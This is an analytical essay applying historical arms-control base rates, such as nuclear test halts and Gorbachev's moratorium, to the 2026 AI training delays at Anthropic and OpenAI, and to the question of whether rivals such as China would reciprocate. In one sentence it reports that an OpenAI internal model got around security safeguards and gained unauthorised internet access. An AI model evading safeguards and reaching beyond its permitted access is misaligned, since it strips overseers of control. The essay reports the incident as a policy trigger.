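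Rivals returned four of the eight decisions made when relations were improving and none of the four made when relations were worsening. This is weak evidence that relations matter, because if they made no difference, all four returns would still fall in the larger group about 14 per cent of the time. The pattern's strength also depends on how the 1985 decision is classified. Relations were better than a year earlier, but Bidgood and Revill point out that mistrust still prevailed. Moving that decision to the worsening group would halve the probability to 7 per cent.

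Belief is the weakest column, with six of the 12 entries in the narrow class unknown and only one a clear yes. American archives are much more open than Russian ones, so we know something about how Washington judged four of Moscow's five decisions, but about how Moscow judged only two of Washington's seven. An American developer wondering how a secretive rival would interpret its restraint needs evidence of Moscow's judgments, and most of that is missing.

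### Which class is the right one?

Any new case belongs to many classes, and each can give a different probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose Russia announced a new halt to nuclear testing while relations with the United States were getting worse. In the narrow class, rivals reciprocated two of three nuclear test halts, two of Moscow's five initiatives, and none of the four decisions made while relations were worsening. The estimated chance that the United States would reciprocate could therefore be 67, 40 or 0 per cent.

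After George W. Bush, then a presidential candidate, proposed cutting long-range nuclear weapons without a treaty, Carnegie Endowment (2000) asked whether unilateral action would be enough for the weapons that most directly threatened American territory. It compared the proposal with how Russia had carried out its 1991 pledges on shorter-range weapons. Both are unilateral nuclear cuts, but undetected cheating would be far more dangerous with long-range weapons.

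In a 2007 article, *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem affects every major theory of probability, including those that treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief. He thought part of it disappears once we accept that probabilities are always relative to some condition. "Two of three, given that it is a test halt" and "none of four, given worsening relations" are both correct and don't contradict each other, but this doesn't tell a government which figure to act on.

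A common compromise is to pull each small class towards the wider one:

estimate = (k + m·w) / (n + m)

Here k is the number of returns in the small class, n is the number of cases in it, w is the share of returns in the wide class, and m is the weight given to the wide class, measured in cases. With w at one-third and m at six, the three estimates become 44, 36 and 20 per cent. Six is a judgement, and someone who thought test halts were a special category would choose a lower number.

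Because of Hájek's problem, nobody can justifiably claim to have found the single correct base rate, but the cases are still useful. If the estimated chance of a return is between 20 and 44 per cent in several reasonable classes, a government has good reason neither to count on a return nor to dismiss the possibility. Anyone who reports only one class should have chosen it before seeing the estimate it gives.

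### Twelve cases or one?

All 12 cases in the narrow class involve Washington and Moscow. The wider record has the same problem. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* points out that of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only the United States and Russia have ever negotiated limits on their arsenals. The same leaders also recur across the 12 cases. Gorbachev took part in three, including two of the four successful exchanges, and without them the share of successes falls from four of 12 (33 per cent) to two of nine (22 per cent).

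Cases that resemble each other contain less information than the same number of unrelated cases. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r measures how closely the outcomes are related, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Even a modest r of 0.2 reduces 12 cases to the equivalent of fewer than four. The range for the share returned then widens from 14–61 per cent to about 7–76 per cent, which excludes very little.

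The best remedy is to include rivals other than the United States and the Soviet Union. India and Pakistan both declared halts to nuclear testing after their 1998 tests, and both halts have survived repeated crises without a binding agreement. Counting India's halt in the wide class as a returned decision would raise the share from five of 15 to six of 16. Rabia Akhtar, who contributed a commentary to Bidgood and Revill's study, thinks such steps in South Asia have helped more by gaining time than by leading to treaties. That is a useful result, and American and Soviet cases could not have provided it.

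The narrow class is decent evidence about how Washington and Moscow treated each other over seven decades. Until researchers add more such pairs, its 12 cases are closer to one long example than to 12 separate ones as evidence about any other pair of rivals.

### Comparing unlike events

Many historians would object to putting tanks, germs and satellites in one table. Each decision had its own causes, and a "yes" in two rows can describe very different events. Khrushchev's troop cuts freed men for farms and factories, while Gorbachev's removed tanks that had threatened Western Europe for decades. Timing can also make a case hard to repeat. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports Zaidi and Dafoe's view that the years just after 1945 were a rare period when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race.

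But anyone who cites a precedent is already comparing unlike events, usually without saying which features matter. A table at least makes the comparison explicit, so a historian can object to a particular entry. The cases also don't have to be very similar, since we can ask whether a rival gave up anything in return for restraint on tanks or on germ weapons.

Comparisons with AI need particular care about what is being measured. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with successful arms control on eight dimensions and concludes that AI is less favourable for coordination on most of them. It describes this assessment as qualitative, not a measured ranking. It also warns that the time available to govern dangerous AI is a guess, unlike the time past treaties took, which is on record.

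The historians are right that a table can't explain why a rival responded as it did. The entry for 1969 records only that Moscow exploited American restraint. A reader needs the full history to learn that Soviet biologists wanted money and that the treaty had no inspectors. The best use of the table is to choose which histories to read, including dull failures that nobody would otherwise pick.

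## What the wider class implies for AI slowdowns in 2026

Two American AI companies delayed training in the autumn of 2026, and the questions in the historical tables apply to both. Lotz reported that OpenAI held back its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic's delay in November did not follow an incident, so it looks more like the decisions in the tables.

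### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developers intend, and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Research continued during the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research how to make later models more capable.

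Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The two assessments differ largely because Anthropic stopped one training run but continued its research. If its researchers find a better training method in December, the January run can use it.

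The 14-day wait got less attention but might matter more. The project estimates that if developers kept to it throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the project expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

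Anthropic had undertaken since 2023 to pause if its models outran its safety measures, but in February 2026, nine months before the delay, it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Dropping the commitments was compatible with the later delay, just as the United States continued its nuclear test halt after Eisenhower ended the commitment in 1959. But the Soviet Union couldn't count on the halt continuing, and Anthropic's competitors are now in a similar position. Amodei still says that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but only the company would know when it had reached that conclusion.

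The table below applies some of the historical entries to the decisions of 2026.

| Decision | Value given up | How a rival could check | Reversal | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training delay, September | Unknown | Poorly | Quick | Disputed |
| Anthropic pretraining delay, November | Low | Poorly | Quick | Too recent |
| Anthropic 14-day wait, November | Low | Poorly | Quick | Too recent |

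The OpenAI entry is disputed because Anthropic delayed training two months later but gave reasons unrelated to OpenAI. Someone applying the coding rules strictly would count that delay as a return, though a historian would probably consider it a coincidence.

Three decisions in the narrow class of American and Soviet or Russian cases were also hard to check and quick to reverse: Khrushchev's troop cuts, Carter's deferral of the neutron bomb and Russia's 2019 missile moratorium. Rivals reciprocated none of these, but they reciprocated three of the six decisions that gave up little. After the same adjustment towards the wide class as before, the estimated chance of reciprocation is 22 per cent based on the first group and 42 per cent based on the second. Neither figure deserves much weight, because the groups were picked after the outcomes were known and none of the actors was a company.

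### Who believed it

Some people who want AI to slow down welcomed the delay without being sure it was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that an employee would expose it. Another commenter thought the company was making greater sacrifices elsewhere, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

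The question about the training cycle is reasonable, because a company with no interest in safety might also leave a gap between training runs and call it restraint. Anthropic announced its delay when it was already under way, which made this possibility harder to rule out. Osgood had advised governments to announce each step before taking it, which gives a rival time to look for a change.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise is some evidence that investors did not expect the delay to cost the company much. On that evidence, a rival looking for a costly signal would not find one in the delay.

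Other critics thought that the companies wanted to shut out competition. The day after Amodei's September essay, the computer scientist Srikumar (2026) published *A Call for a Pause*, a satirical letter from a cocaine cartel. The cartel warns that cocaine might turn everyone into werewolves, proposes a worldwide moratorium on new producers, and promises to make only ethical cocaine in the meantime. Amodei had written in his essay that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation already got it accused of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. That is a reasonable worry about rules for the whole industry, but it fits the November delay badly because the delay held back only Anthropic.

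The critics who wanted more restraint were at least as harsh. On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported. The organisers also cited the February decision. They wrote before Amodei announced the delay, but the delay would not have resolved their complaint, because the company can resume training in January without promising anything about the model after that.

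Amodei answers the charge of racing by arguing that a leading company can pull others towards better practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that it also pulls them into a faster race. Both effects are plausible, and the historical cases don't show which is larger, because no government in them claimed to be building a weapon quickly to make its rivals more careful.

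### The Chinese response

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, answered questions about the September calls on two consecutive days. Xinhua's English report, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), makes his first answer sound like a dismissal of AI's risks. The Chinese text in 观察者网's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026) gives a different impression. Reuters had asked him about both the calls to slow down and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American national security. Guo criticised people who spread "threat narratives", which is a natural response to the claim about China.

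When Bloomberg asked him to elaborate the next day, Guo said that the faster AI advanced, the more promptly its overseers had to improve their safeguards against losing control of it. He said a few countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution by themselves, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. Chinese authorities had published a new version of their AI safety framework the day before. Beijing was therefore willing to publicly acknowledge the danger, but much less willing to credit the Americans who were asking for a slowdown.

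The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, more bluntly called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China, according to Castillo and Chan (2026) in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. A state newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but it had some evidence, since Amodei had asked Washington in the same essay to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also limited China's access to computing power.

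Amodei's plan is clearer about what American companies should do than about what China would have to do in return, or what it would get. A Chinese official who wanted to reciprocate would have trouble knowing where to start. Carter made a similar mistake over the neutron bomb by making a vague request and sending a mixed message.

President Trump made the message harder to believe when, the day after the September essay, he played down calls for his government to step in and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". If Chinese officials treat American companies as extensions of the state, as some Chinese military researchers did with AlphaGo, they have good reason to give the president's words more weight than a chief executive's.

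None of this shows what Chinese leaders think of the November delay. Guo spoke more than two months before it, and a spokesman's answers are a poor guide to private belief, so the belief column should read "unknown". The governments made a little progress in September, when the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In the small historical sample, rivals returned restraint only when relations were improving, so the hotline may do more for a future pause than one company's six-week halt in training.

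### Whether to pause alone

People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about whether anyone should stop first. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so slowing down at home can't be enough. In July Axios' *First look* (2026) described a report recommending a "verified slowdown", agreed by the United States and China, that would spread development over perhaps a decade.

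The nuclear test halts of 1958 and 1963 are the best precedents for Lifland's plan. Both accompanied negotiations, and the other side could verify them from a distance. Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium is the most worrying precedent, because the United States wanted new warheads and kept testing while it lasted. Lifland's pause would fail in the same way if China wanted advanced AI more than it feared it, however serious the United States seemed about pausing.

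The blogger Scott Alexander objects to telling careful developers to stop regardless of what their rivals do, a strategy he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*). He would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments. Failing that, he wants the most safety-minded companies to agree to pause together, as he repeated in a reply quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. But he doubts that a global pause will happen, and fears that if careful companies drop out now, reckless ones will be ahead when it matters.

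Alexander's argument about exploitation is fairly strong. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the supporter of a pause accepts that China might refuse a deal, or agree to one and secretly cheat. The Soviet germ weapons programme shows that a great power can do this for years. Rivals clearly exploited two of the 12 decisions in the narrow class, but the United States did not clearly end up worse off in either case. A country that lost a decisive lead in AI might end up worse off.

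Historical precedent gives much less support to his fallback plan. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the programmer and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises it as a plan for the careful companies to widen their lead, pause together when AI is about to become really dangerous, and release a safer system just before the others catch up. Buterin argues that this is the same as racing in practice, and a rival would probably agree. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when the United States alone had the bomb, and a country watching American companies pull ahead would find their promise of a late pause even harder to trust. It could also mistake the pause for the final stage of the race.

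A pause among AI companies has better historical support. Competing biologists largely kept to the gene-splicing moratorium of 1974, though they gave up a few months of publications, whereas AI companies would be risking their business.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which one company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research too. The company moves the staff to alignment and products so that it doesn't have to fire them. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, it resumes training.

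Bunn and Holloway found that conditional offers worked best for getting a specific response. A company also risks much less if it can resume training than if it has given it up permanently. Irving's plan avoids a weakness in Carter's because a competitor would know what to match.

One difficulty is that Irving would let the company define the pause to suit its own teams and bring in a common definition later. This makes the pause easier to start, but the small nuclear experiments at Los Alamos in 1960 show how a private definition can look like cheating from outside. Another difficulty is deciding when the pause has failed. A company with shareholders is unlikely to wait as long as Gorbachev did, and Irving points out that companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how their rivals are responding, which they are not used to doing.

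In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) doubt that reassurance would be enough even if China believed it. They argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling China to get a mutual deal. The Soviet Union's refusal to discuss limits on strategic weapons until it had caught up supports their claim about second place. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a partial exception. Japan accepted a limit of three battleships for every five American ones, but it resented the ratio and later left the treaty. A country may accept second place for a while, particularly if it can't afford to race.

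NATO's missile decision of December 1979 is the closest precedent for combining a threat with an offer, and it took eight years to produce the INF Treaty. A threat to hold back China might make a deal more attractive, but it would also confirm the view already held at the Global Times, and so might make American restraint look less sincere.

### Where AI differs from the past cases

The companies are private, which mostly makes a slowdown harder for outsiders to believe. Anthropic can't bind OpenAI, let alone the US government, so a foreign government could believe Amodei completely and still expect the United States to race. An old online discussion, *ai pause will likely backfire*, includes the argument that a halt by a single company or country isn't credible without assurances. But companies have staff who change jobs and talk to journalists, and Anthropic has begun working with outside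 evaluators who have roughly the access of an employee. These evaluators could tell a competitor or an American regulator whether pretraining had stopped. The Chinese government would trust them less unless it had some part in choosing them.

Restraint can also spread between private companies through hiring, even if they don't believe in it. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Washington and Moscow didn't compete for staff in this way, which is one reason the historical base rate might underestimate how likely competing American companies are to show restraint. This reasoning doesn't apply to a government that Anthropic doesn't compete with for recruits.

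Commercial motives make it harder to believe that a short delay is an act of restraint. A company may need time to secure its systems or finish another product, and may call the delay a sacrifice to please regulators and customers. Governments had mixed motives too, but a company can profit from a reputation for caution more directly than an army can. A long delay is more credible because every month without a new model gives customers another reason to leave, so a competitor would have much stronger evidence of restraint after six months than after six weeks.

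Outsiders can see a large data centre and estimate its electricity use, but they can't tell from this whether its chips are pretraining a new model, refining an old one or answering customers' questions. A pause in training is therefore much harder to check than a halt to large nuclear tests, though probably easier than a ban on biological weapons. Records from the chips could make a pause easier to check, as Daley suggests, but Anthropic's delay did not include any that a rival could inspect.

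When AI progress is fast, a country gives up more with each week of real restraint, so even a fairly short halt could be a credible signal if it stopped research as well as training. But suspicious rivals usually need time to be convinced, as Gorbachev found during his moratorium of nearly 19 months. If Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind, an American pause as long as Gorbachev's would outlast the lead, and China could overtake the United States before Chinese officials had decided whether the pause was sincere.
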